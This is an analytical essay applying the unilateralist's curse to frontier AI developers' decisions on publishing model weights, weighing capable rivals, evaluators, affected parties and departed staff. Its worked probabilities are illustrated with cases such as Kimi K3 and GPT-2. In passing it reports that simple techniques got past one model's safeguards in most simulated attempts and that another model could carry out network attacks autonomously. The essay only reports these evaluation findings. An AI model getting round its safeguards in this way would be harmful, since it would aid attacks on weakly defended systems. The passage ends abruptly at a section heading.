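# Which actors' restraint an AI developer should count when deciding whether to defer

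## The unilateralist's curse and the question of whom to count

An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, cannot take them back. Anyone can copy them, and removing the built-in safeguards takes little skill or money. If the developer has misjudged the danger, the caution of every other developer cannot undo the mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one of its well-meaning members can take it alone. The paper proposes that each actor give weight to the others' restraint, meaning that they have not taken the step or have spoken against it, but it leaves open which others a developer should count.

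Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, faced such a decision in July 2026. It launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), promised to release the weights on 27 July, which left it eleven days to change its mind. The strongest American models stayed closed, available to customers only through their developers' own services. Anthropic, one of those developers, wrote that month that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", though it also opposed a ban on open weights and called harmless open models a public good. Moonshot went ahead, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported. The release may well have done more good than harm, but the case is useful because one company, on its own judgement, made the decision for everyone.

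Developers normally decide on their own whether to release a model openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise describes the decision as left to each developer's judgement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to stop offering new frontier models to the public.

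### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N actors who are all considering the same step. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm to everyone. The step's true value, V, is positive if the step is beneficial and negative if it is harmful. Nobody can observe V directly, so each actor estimates it as V plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors. Each actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, and the step is taken if even one of them does.

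Suppose the step is harmful, so that V is negative. An actor goes wrong when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then goes wrong with probability 1 − F(−V) and judges rightly with probability F(−V). All N actors judge rightly with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, and so the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is

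P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If a step has a true value of −1 and actors' errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone actor wrongly takes the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 29% with two actors, 40% with three, just under 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each is as careful as the lone actor. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that this chance approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors are capped too low to make the step look good.

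No matching loss occurs with beneficial steps. If the true value is +1, five independent actors miss the opportunity only when all five underestimate it badly enough to hold back, which happens in about 1 in 10,000 cases. This asymmetry arises because the most favourable estimate decides. The highest of several estimates tends to exceed the true value, and by more as the number of estimates grows. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overrated the prize. The average of independent estimates, by contrast, tends to move closer to the true value as the group grows.

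Under these assumptions, the result depends only on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the errors. Doubling the spread has the same effect as halving the harm, and either change raises the figure for five actors from 58% to 84%. In a reply to the paper, Armstrong (2016) argued that the curse is stronger for small chances of enormous damage, such as those from gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. There is little data on such risks, so conclusions depend heavily on the analyst's choice of model, and different actors reach very different views. Forecasts of catastrophic misuse of AI are based on similarly little data.

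*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, lists five conditions for the curse: the actors share goals, each can act alone, the step they are considering matters to those goals, their judgement is fallible, and each decides on its own judgement. AI developers clearly can act alone and misjudge. Their goals overlap less, since they also compete for customers, but this does not exempt them from the curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume pure altruism to show that the curse arises even without selfishness, and a commercial motive to release adds a further source of error.

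The assumption that each actor follows its own estimate is more open to challenge. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* proves that fully rational altruists would not behave this way. An actor's choice makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, and if the others were following their own estimates, their restraint is evidence against the step. A rational actor would allow for this in advance and would not act on a barely positive estimate. Real people do this only in part. In the experiments behind *It Only Takes One*, participants typically acted too often, as the model predicts. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this dislike reduced the excess where only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier AI has few actors and high stakes, so the 58% is better taken as a demonstration of how the number of actors matters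 than as a forecast of how often a developer will blunder.

### A vote needs a list of voters

Bostrom and colleagues respond to the curse with the principle of conformity, which applies to actors who are motivated by the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Each should lower its chance of doing so to the level at which, if everyone in that position did the same, the group could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. Actors can comply by sharing their evidence and talking until they agree, by correcting their own estimates for the curse, or by keeping their beliefs but letting the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Deference here covers any case in which other actors' judgements change a developer's decision, whether or not they also change its mind.

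The paper proposes a majority-vote norm for actors who will not reach agreement by talking. Each actor should promote a vote among those capable of taking the step, abide by the result, and encourage the others to abide by it. If no vote is possible, an actor should go ahead only if it judges that a majority of the capable actors would approve. The table shows the chance that the same harmful step, with a true value of −1, goes ahead under each arrangement.

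| Number of actors | Any one may act | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Extra actors make the outcome worse when each may act alone and better when they vote, at least while their errors remain independent. Voting is also as reliable for good steps as for bad ones, so five voters would reject a step worth +1 only 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule does much better than letting each actor act alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting the tallest capable person decide for everyone, which would bring the risk back to 16%, the same as for a lone actor, however many others there were.

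A developer cannot hold a vote, or imagine one, without knowing who the voters are. If it instead stands down after hearing enough objections, it still needs to know how many actors could have objected. Ten objections would be a large majority of twelve actors but only 1% of a thousand. A developer that stood down whenever any one of five actors objected would abandon a step worth +1 in 58% of cases. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic estimate decides instead of the most optimistic. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has also pointed out the need to know the total number of actors, and has called defining the reference class, the set of actors whose judgements are counted, the hardest thing about the curse.

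Under the majority-vote norm, the voters are the actors capable of taking the step, but Bostrom and colleagues question their own choice. They suggest that the vote might include everyone competent enough to evaluate the step, for the sake of accuracy, or everyone the step would affect, for moral reasons. In their example, two of the three actors who could take a step favour it, but it would affect millions of others, almost all of whom think it harmful. They add that a vote limited to capable actors may leave out those who lack the ability only because they had already judged the step unwise. They also suggest that the vote might exclude a capable actor who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

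"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives arguments for counting more actors and for counting fewer, but says, "We cannot assess these arguments here." It adds only that the capable actors would, in many cases, be relatively easy to identify. That makes it convenient to count only them, but it has no bearing on whether a vote among them tends to reach the right answer, or on whether anyone left out has grounds for complaint.

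The choice of whom to count can reverse the verdict, and counting more people does not always favour caution. The 2013 version of the paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the American war in Vietnam. Most of the people cleared to read the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, while the American public, or opponents of the war elsewhere, might have voted for it. Bostrom and colleagues used the case to show that the result depends heavily on how one defines the group of voters. An actor who wants to publish can look for a sympathetic group as easily as one who wants to stop a publication, so the reasons for including someone should not depend on how that person is likely to vote.

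### Three grounds for counting an actor

One such reason is capability, meaning that the actor could take the step itself, now or soon. N in the formula is the number of capable actors. Each one adds another chance that somebody will overestimate the step's value, and any capable actor left out of an agreement to hold back can still take the step.

A different reason to count an actor's restraint is that its judgement may be evidence about the true value of the step. The strength of that evidence doesn't depend directly on whether the actor could take the step itself. An expert who owns no computers may have studied the danger for years, while a company with a model ready for release may never have looked into it. The weight an actor's objection deserves as evidence depends on how much more likely the actor would be to object if the step were harmful than if it were beneficial.

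An actor may also have a moral claim to be heard, most obviously because it would bear the consequences of a mistake. This claim does not depend on skill at forecasting, and it may hold even if the developer learns nothing new about the size of the risk from the actor's opinion.

These grounds can pick out entirely different groups, as Kimi K3 shows. The actors capable of a comparable step in July 2026 were the other developers that held models of similar strength and could have published the weights. The evidence ground favoured the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested K3 but had no rival model to release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed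 an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Because it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The owners of such systems had a moral claim because they would have suffered the harm from an error, although they had no model to release and no test results to offer.

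A vote of the capable developers would have left out the testers and the potential victims. Polling only the testers would have excluded the other companies that could do the same thing the following month. The institutes' report also contained findings but no recommendation about the release, so a developer that wanted to count the institutes' judgement would first have had to infer it.

Some developers already draw up lists of this kind, at least for gathering evidence. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, decided to publish its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. It sought their findings but did not give them a vote on the release. A developer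 asking whose restraint should affect its decision has a much wider range of actors to consider: rival labs, academics, safety organisations, governments and the public.

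## Counting only those able to take the step

The narrowest definition of the reference class includes all and only the actors who could take the step themselves. The one advantage Bostrom and colleagues give for this definition is that the group would often be easy to identify.

The paper's own examples give this claim mixed support. Until the late 1970s, as far as anyone knew, only four governments understood the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A list of capable actors made a year earlier would have included the four governments but not the magazine. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty advanced nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's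 Curse*, replied that most cities could probably afford to do it too, and that with so many capable actors, somebody almost certainly would.

In frontier AI, the number of actors able to take a step depends on which step the developer is considering and how far ahead it looks. Counting them looks easier here because a handful of famous companies lead the field.

### Which step, and how soon

Very few organisations can train a model that leads the field. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do, with Google close behind. That puts N, the number of actors able to take this step, at about three.

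Developers able to use a powerful model only inside the company are harder to count, because such use may leave no public trace. Anthropic and OpenAI both reportedly hold models well beyond those they sell, and outsiders cannot tell who else does. Public scores therefore give only a minimum number of developers able to take this step.

Any company that can offer a model through its own service can also publish the weights. Moonshot did both with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering it as a service in October 2026 and releasing the weights in November. Once the weights are public, however, anyone with suitable hardware can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, and nobody could list all the people able to do that.

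Actors that could take the step soon also count, so the number of actors to count depends on how quickly others catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

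In cybersecurity the gap is somewhat wider. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a similar gap for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

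A developer looking three months ahead might therefore count Moonshot for a step that depends on general ability but not for one that depends on hacking skill. If it looks seven months ahead, it should count Moonshot for both.

These gaps cover only the leading open-weight developers, but the formula must include every developer that has caught up. Epoch AI's scores by model and release date allow a rough count. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The table shows when other developers came within half a point of that score or passed it. It also shows how the risk changes as the group grows, if each developer acts on its own estimate of a harmful step whose true value is −1.

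| By the end of | Developers at about GPT-5's level | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1: OpenAI | 16% |
| November 2025 | 3: also Google and Anthropic | 40% |
| April 2026 | 7: also Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai | 70% |

The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the exact order means little. The list may also leave out developers, and the percentages assume independent errors. Even so, a developer with a GPT-5-level model in August 2025 would have found no other developer that had one, though at least six were less than nine months from having one.

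How far ahead a developer should look depends on how long the step would remain harmful. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the timing fits the gaps that AISI and Barry measured. If defenders needed one month to repair the software, Anthropic had few other actors to count. If they needed a year, it should have counted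 every developer likely to catch up within that year, and expected its own restraint to give defenders only part of the time they needed.

### Acting without seeing the others' judgements

The number of actors able to take the step matters most to an actor that cannot find out what the others think. Its choice makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should act only if the step would still look worthwhile assuming everyone else's estimate of its value was too low to act on. In practice, it should require a higher estimate of its own before acting.

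Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher. They assume that the true values of steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which makes good and bad steps equally common. Each actor's error follows the same distribution and is independent of the others'. Everyone knows all this, and everyone acts only if their own estimate exceeds the same threshold, T. The threshold that gives the group the best expected result satisfies

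E(V | own estimate = T, and the other N − 1 estimates are below T) = 0

An actor whose estimate is exactly T, and who learns that all the others' estimates were lower, should expect the step to do no net good or harm. The threshold is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors, and 1 for four, which is one standard deviation of error above the point at which the step starts to look worthwhile. Solving the same equation for the groups in the table above gives about 0.8 for three developers and 1.3 for seven.

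The thresholds depend on how the other actors decide. If one of two actors ignores the unilateralist's curse and acts on any estimate above zero, its restraint means that its estimate was negative, not merely below 0.54 as it would if both actors adjusted for the curse. The other actor's threshold therefore rises to 0.84. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often apply the method, since the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. A developer cannot use 0.54 directly in a release policy, but it can still require a stronger case for acting without knowing the others' estimates when more actors could do the same.

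Even perfect reasoning does not make it safe to act without information about the other actors. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes how the reasoning can become circular. If the others' silence means that they think the step is bad, I should stay silent too. But they can reason the same way, and if everyone stays silent whatever they think, their silence is not evidence and I should go back to trusting my own judgement. In the essay's simplified model, where each actor has either a good or a bad impression of the step, the solution is for actors with a good impression to go ahead only some of the time, at random.

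One of its examples has fifteen actors whose impressions are each right three times in four. Each actor with a good impression should go ahead with probability of about 15%. The group still takes the step 43% of the time when it is harmful, and fails to take it 18% of the time when it is beneficial. If the same actors took a majority vote, they would make each mistake less than 2% of the time.

### Once the judgements are known

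A developer that has learned the others' judgements should combine them with its own and act on the result, without also raising its threshold. The higher threshold is for a developer that doesn't know those judgements and has to allow for what the others probably think, given that they have held back. Once it knows what they think, it learns nothing more from their restraint.

Suppose four equally reliable developers estimate the value of a step at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. All four estimates are below 1, so if the developers could not communicate, each would rightly hold back. If they share their estimates, they learn that all four think the step is good. The average is 0.7, which becomes an expected value of 0.56 after adjusting for the assumption that good and bad steps are equally common, so they should go ahead. If the developer at 0.8 had instead found the others at −0.5, −0.8 and −1.5,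 the average would be −0.5 and it should stop.

The next table compares the rules for four actors, under the same assumptions about error.

| Rule | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 50% | 0.06% |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 1 | 9% | 6% |
| They act together if their average is above 0 | 2% | 2% |
| They act together if their average is above 1 | less than 0.01% | 50% |

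The last rule counts the others' caution twice. It avoids the remaining 2% of harmful steps at the price of half the beneficial ones.

Developers often have less information than this. They may know that their rivals have held back, but not why or how strongly they felt. The raised threshold allows for that restraint, so a developer should count it only once, either as an observation or as part of the threshold. The more the rivals themselves allow for the curse, the weaker the evidence their restraint provides against the step. A rival that acts on any estimate above zero is about five times as likely to hold back from a step worth −1 as from one worth +1. A rival that acts only on estimates above 1 is about twice as likely to, because it also holds back from half of the steps worth +1.

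### A capable student

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest of four versions immediately but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, for nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared uses such as fake news and impersonation. A list of other actors to consult might have included the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face and Salesforce, which were all working on language models and considering how to release them, but it would not have included Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who trained a model of the same size and wrote of plans to publish it.

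Leahy talked to researchers and decided against releasing the copy of GPT-2. In the published account, *Addendum*, Leahy admits to having known little about the model at first: "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on". Leahy had rented or borrowed hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's and assumed that the copy would be about as good as the original. With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that it was far worse. On three standard language tests where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

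On those figures, Leahy could not yet take the step that OpenAI was worried about. But he believed that the faults were easy to fix, and that someone else could use the model as a shortcut to a stronger one. An actor that has the hardware and a method needing only some corrections could take the step soon, so it belongs in the count.

A group at Brown University made the opposite choice. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and released its weights while OpenAI was still withholding the original, partly to show that others could do it. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated actors could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI decided. They had found little evidence of misuse by then, so the release may have been harmless or even useful. But Leahy's restraint could not keep such a model out of circulation once another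 group chose to release one.

OpenAI could count Leahy only because he had spoken up. A student who trained the same model, decided not to release it and told nobody would have been just as capable, but OpenAI would not have known to count them. A developer can partly get around this by estimating how many people have the means rather than trying to name them. In 2019, that meant estimating how many people had enough computing power and could follow OpenAI's published description. The number changes quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at about $20. No student could train a leading model alone in 2026, but students can alter one whose weights are public.

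The estimate need not be exact, because the threshold rises more slowly as the group grows. Going from one actor to four raises it by 1, while going from four to seven adds only about 0.3. For a developer that cannot consult anyone, the serious mistake is to believe it is the only actor able to take the step.

Leahy's case also shows that an actor can be capable of taking a step without being a good judge of it. Leahy had the hardware and the code, and so belonged in the count, but had misjudged the model's strength and admitted to using measures without understanding the mathematics behind them. The researchers who changed Leahy's mind did not need a copy of GPT-2 for their arguments to be sound. In the model of the curse, four capable developers who pool their estimates take a step worth −1 about 2% of the time. If they add the estimates of four outside experts who are equally accurate,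 make independent errors and have no model to release, the figure falls to 0.2%. There are still four capable actors, so the curse would be just as strong if they stopped consulting one another. Capability determines how many actors could make the mistake alone, but a developer needs another test to decide whose judgement can help it avoid the mistake.

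## Actors who stayed out because they judged the step unwise

An actor usually has to work to become capable of taking the step. An AI developer raises money, buys chips, hires staff and trains a model, and it is more likely to do this if it expects the result to be good. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suspect that a vote among capable actors would be skewed, since it would leave out anyone who judged the project a bad idea and gave up developing the means.

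The argument has four premises:

1. Actors form a view of the step before they are able to take it.
2. Those who judge it harmful are less likely to acquire the means.
3. An actor's early view resembles the one it would express in a vote.
4. The actors who stayed out judged about as well as those who went on.

If all four conditions hold, a vote limited to capable actors leaves out evidence, most of which counts against the step. This is selection bias, which arises when the criterion for including actors is linked to how they would vote. Bostrom and colleagues don't estimate the size of this bias, but their model could be used to do so.

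In a hypothetical case, 100 actors are deciding whether to build something whose true value is −1. Their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and only those with positive estimates build. About 16 build, and their estimates average +0.53. The estimates of the 84 who stay out average −1.29. All 16 builders would vote for the step, even though the average estimate across all 100 actors is −1, the true value.

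The builders would be unanimous whether the step was good or bad, so polling only them gives no evidence of which it is. If the true value were +1, about 84 actors would build, and all 84 would vote in favour. The number of builders is more useful, since it would be about 16 for the bad step and 84 for the good one, but a developer can interpret it only if it knows how many others considered building.

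The weakest premise is that early views persist. Years can pass between the decision to build and the vote, and builders run tests in the meantime. Suppose each builder makes a new estimate at the time of the vote, and its error is partly correlated with the error in the first estimate. A correlation of 0 means the builder has judged afresh, and 1 means its estimate has not changed. The results below are for a step worth −1.

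| Correlation between old and new errors | Builders who favour the step | Chance that a majority of five builders approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Builders who have fully reconsidered are as reliable as actors picked at random, but those who have only half reconsidered approve the harmful step ten times as often. Before relying on other developers' approval, a developer should find out what those developers have learned since they started building and whether any of it could have changed their minds.

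### What an absence is worth

The premise that pessimists are less likely to acquire the means to take the step is easier to test. If absence always reflects judgement, an actor has an 84% chance of staying out of a step worth −1 and a 16% chance of staying out of one worth +1. An absence is then about 5.3 times as probable if the step is harmful as if it is beneficial, which is its likelihood ratio. Ten independent absences would have a combined ratio of almost 18 million, enough to outweigh almost any evidence that the step is beneficial.

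Few actors stay out only because they judged the step unwise. Suppose that 90% would be absent anyway, for lack of money, chips or staff. The probability of absence is then 98.4% if the step is harmful and 91.6% if it is beneficial, and the ratio falls to about 1.07. Ten absences together give a ratio of only about 2, which is useful but modest evidence. It would move a developer from even odds to thinking the step 67% likely to be harmful.

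Unlike the evidence from an absence, the evidence from a builder does not weaken when many other actors are too poor to take part. Among actors with the means, 16% build if the step is harmful and 84% if it is beneficial, so each builder is 5.3 times as probable if the step is beneficial. It would take about 23 of the weakened absences to balance one builder.

That calculation assumes that builders build because they approve. If half of the actors with the means would build regardless of their views, each one that builds favours the step by a ratio of only 1.6, while each one that doesn't still counts against it by 5.3. Frontier AI looks closer to this second case. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all thought AI development needed to slow down, but that competition and the profit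 motive stood in the way. Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training to investigate safety incidents, but according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), both were also said to be working on more powerful models. An executive may believe that the race is dangerous, that it will happen anyway, and that the company can run it more carefully than its rivals. Such a company builds because it thinks its own participation helps, which doesn't mean it thinks the step is good.

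The absences worth looking for are therefore those of actors that had the means to build. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its ten absent actors could have built and the other nine could not. The ratio for the ten rises from 2 to 5.3, and the one capable actor accounts for all of it. Most universities without a frontier model probably lack the chips, so their absence is hardly evidence about the danger, though a university researcher's stated opinion may still be evidence.

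For restraint to count, the actor must also have thought about the step. Bostrom and colleagues recount that many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but the country had virtually none until Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Most other landowners had probably never considered importing rabbits, so Austin could have learned little from their restraint, even though it looks wise in hindsight.

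In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Their restraint was much more informative because they had the skills to do the work, had considered it, and gave their reason for stopping. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on guidelines for how the research should proceed. Anyone who counted the microbiologists as opponents after that would have been relying on a judgement they had since revised.

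Some informative absences cannot be observed. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists did the same. Each would have had the knowledge and a reason for silence, so their absence would have had a high ratio, but none could have counted the others. When war broke out, Rotblat judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project.

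### When cautious staff leave

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, then left because he concluded that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed and that the United States was more likely to use the weapon offensively. A poll of the scientists who remained would have missed his judgement. A poll inside an AI company could likewise miss people who objected to a step and left before the company took it.

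William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, described such a case in 2024. OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger all of humanity. The draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive asked whether staff could not imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems at the High or Critical level unless it could first reduce the risk. The company made the commitment, although its chief executive kept the final say on whether a system was safe enough. By the time Saunders wrote his account, many or all of the people who had objected to releasing Critical systems had left.

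If OpenAI had repeated the discussion with those who remained, it would probably have heard fewer objections, even though it had learned nothing new about the risk. But this is one participant's recollection, and it does not include how many of those who kept quiet also left, so nobody can tell how much more likely the objectors were to leave.

A worked example shows how large the effect could be. A company asks 100 employees about a step worth −1, and 16 are in favour. The half of the staff whose estimates are below −1 then resign. Among those who remain, the average estimate is −0.20 and 32% favour the step. If the company fills the vacancies with people who favour the step, the average rises to +0.16 and 66 of the 100 employees are in favour, although no one has changed their mind and the step is just as harmful.

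Departures from AI companies can be hard to interpret, but some leavers have given reasons that bear directly on releases. When Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson said that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson argued that releasing systems and then fixing the problems guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He had worked on a dozen launches and his criticism applies to launches in general, so a developer planning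 another one has reason to count it.

Other exits are weaker evidence about any particular step. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within a week, for varying reasons. One warned that the world was in peril. CNN (2026) reported that another was worried about the technology's potential for manipulating users. It would be a mistake to count these exits as four judgments against releasing a model's weights. Many people who leave give no reason at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected the other safety researchers who had resigned shared his view that the company was not ready for what it was close to building, but that he could not speak for all of them.

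Silence was not always voluntary. Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who stayed. OpenAI then presented departing employees with agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to roll back these agreements after they became public, but while they applied, a leaver's silence was poor evidence of having no objection.

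A dismissal is the company's decision, so it is not evidence of what the employee thought of a step. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), for example, mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Dismissals can still skew a later poll of the staff if the people dismissed were more cautious than those who remain.

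People can also leave a company and remain among the capable actors. John Schulman, who had led alignment at OpenAI, went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety staff had founded. A developer that polls only its own employees will therefore not hear from the people it has lost, but it may if it also consults its rivals.

### Worried people who stay

The example of the 100 employees also assumes that the most pessimistic people leave, which is only partly true. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and stayed. His colleague Samuel Marks also stayed and, as Nolan reported, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. In July, more than 1,100 people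 working at frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about how to respond to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Coxon's complaint that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. After Coxon's exit, a poll of the remaining researchers would show little change in how large they think the danger is, but one fewer vote against continuing to build.

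Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, since someone who resigns the week after becoming rich may simply want a rest. It has less bearing on whether he was right. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to.

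A developer should count each leaver's judgement once, however many people read about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Leike's nearly identical one from 2024, which drew 6.1 million. He warns that repeated exposure alone can make a belief seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

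### Organisations founded on worry

Safety organisations, which study the dangers of AI or campaign about them, have the opposite bias, because most of the people who found them or apply to work in them are already worried. Suppose a step does no net good or harm, so its true value is 0, and only people who estimate its value below −1 join. These people make up 16% of the population, and their average estimate is −1.53. A developer that treated them as random draws from the population would conclude that the step was seriously harmful. If it polled five of them and five people chosen at random, the average would be about −0.76, still far too low.

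Polling equal numbers of builders and safety organisations does not make their biases cancel. The table shows why, assuming that builders have estimates above 0 and safety organisations have estimates below −1.

| True value of the step | Builders' average | Safety organisations' average | Average of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.53 | −1.80 | −0.64 |
| 0 | +0.80 | −1.53 | −0.36 |
| +1 | +1.29 | −1.37 | −0.04 |

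The mixed average is negative even for a step worth +1. It also rises by only 0.6 when the true value rises by 2, so a balanced panel of this kind would give much the same answer whatever the step's true value.

These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because people join safety organisations out of a general worry about AI, not because of their opinion of a release that may be years away. If the correlation between their general worry and their error about a particular step is 0.5, the bias is half as large, and they would rate the neutral step at −0.76 on average. New test results should reduce the bias further.

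Joining out of worry also doesn't show that the worry is mistaken, since some people join after studying the subject. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gives some idea of how unusual the members' views are. It asked machine learning researchers, who were not chosen for their concern, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is not far above that. The questions differed, though, and Hubinger is one person, so the comparison shows only that a safety researcher's worry can be close to the ordinary view in the field.

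### Working backwards from how the group formed

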